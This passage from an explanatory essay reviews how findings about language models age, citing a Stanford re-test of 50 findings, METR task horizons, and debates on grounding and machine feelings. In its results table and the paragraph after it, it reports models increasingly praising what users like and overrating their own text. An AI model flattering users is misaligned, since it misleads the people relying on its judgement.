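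METR's longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, which is a good reason to expect AI to do better on them than on open-ended ones. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. So 27 hours is a poor guide to how long a model could work on, say, a company's strategy before going wrong. The gap doesn't mean that progress on open-ended work has stopped, since METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

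### How quickly findings about models become outdated

The Stanford re-test by Queen and Zou helps to show which kinds of limits last. They repeated the set-up of each of the 50 findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changes with a model's release date, and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They then compared this with the effect in the original paper:

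$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

An *e* of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if *e* is 0.2 or less. For example, a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. This finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%, a fifth of 55%. Because the test uses the trend line, a finding can expire while some models still show the effect strongly.

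To check the set-up, the researchers also ran the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model close to the one in the original study. Netzwoche reports that it invented 59% of its references, so the much lower rates in new models probably reflect a real change in the models.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up a right answer when a user objects |
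| Weakened | 17 | The reversal curse, errors in niche subjects, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Rating one's own text too highly, praising what the user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Of the nine findings about reasoning, five no longer hold and the other four have weakened. Of the ten about models that judge or review texts, three still hold or have become stronger. This fits the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because a program can check a sum much more easily than a judgement. Models also increasingly praise what the user likes, which is unsurprising if developers train them on people's preferences.

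The verdicts on Hofmann's remark about truth are mixed. Models now rarely invent references and are better at sticking to a right answer, but errors in niche subjects have declined less. The birthday argument of Kalai and colleagues would lead us to expect this, since niche facts appear rarely in training text.

The 44% needs careful interpretation. Researchers often cite a finding because it exposes a striking failure, and developers work hardest on well-known failures, so less famous limits may last longer. Newer models may also have trained on the published test questions, so a finding can expire even though the weakness remains in another form.

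The speed at which findings expire is also easy to exaggerate. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, the blogger Stephen Turner (2026) writes that most claims about language models don't hold up a few months after publication. But according to Netzwoche, the researchers estimate that 16% of findings expire within a year and 39% within two. The median of 14.7 months covers only the 22 findings that expired and leaves out the 28 that have lasted longer. Still, Turner gives a good example of the problem. A study published in the journal PLOS One in April 2026 concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain biology questions, but it had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

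### Experience and contact with the world

Scores in mathematics or programming are not evidence for or against Hofmann's remark about feelings and experiences. The AI researcher Benjamin Grewe made a related point in May 2023, in Schlangenotto's article *Who is afraid of ChatGPT?* (2023). He said that AI has never interacted with the world or ridden a bus, so it can understand things only from texts. Grewe's point is about grounding, or what the system has been in contact with, while Hofmann's also concerns feelings, which a system might lack however much contact it has.

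Grewe's premise has become weaker, because many current models also take images as input. A program cuts a picture into small patches and turns each into a vector, and the model processes these vectors along with those of the words. The model can then link the word "red" to the colour values in a photograph as well as to "rose" and "blood". A model that controls a robot also acts, so a wrong guess about where a cup stands has consequences. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This robot was only simulated, and most of what these models know still comes from text, but they can now connect words with more than other words.

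Hofmann denies that any of this gives a machine feelings. A camera records red light, but we don't suppose that it sees anything. Asking a model whether it has feelings doesn't help, because its training text is full of people describing pain and pleasure. It would learn to produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything, and developers can train it to affirm or deny having feelings. Hofmann's denial is plausible, but he states it more firmly than the evidence allows, since there is no agreed test for experience in a machine.

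"Experiences of its own" can also mean, more modestly, events that a system has been through and can report. The chatbots of 2023 had few of these beyond the current conversation. A model that works on a program for hours can describe what happened in its own work, including that its first repair failed and why it tried another. In that sense the remark is dated, though a log file of the same events would also count.

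Hofmann's question about whether intelligence has to be biological depends on the same distinction. If intelligence means solving new problems, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that it doesn't have to be. Horizonte explains that philosophers call AI strong if it really is intelligent and weak if it only simulates intelligent behaviour. This difference doesn't matter for a proof, because a simulated proof that passes every check is a proof. If intelligence also requires feeling something, the question is as open as it was in 2023.
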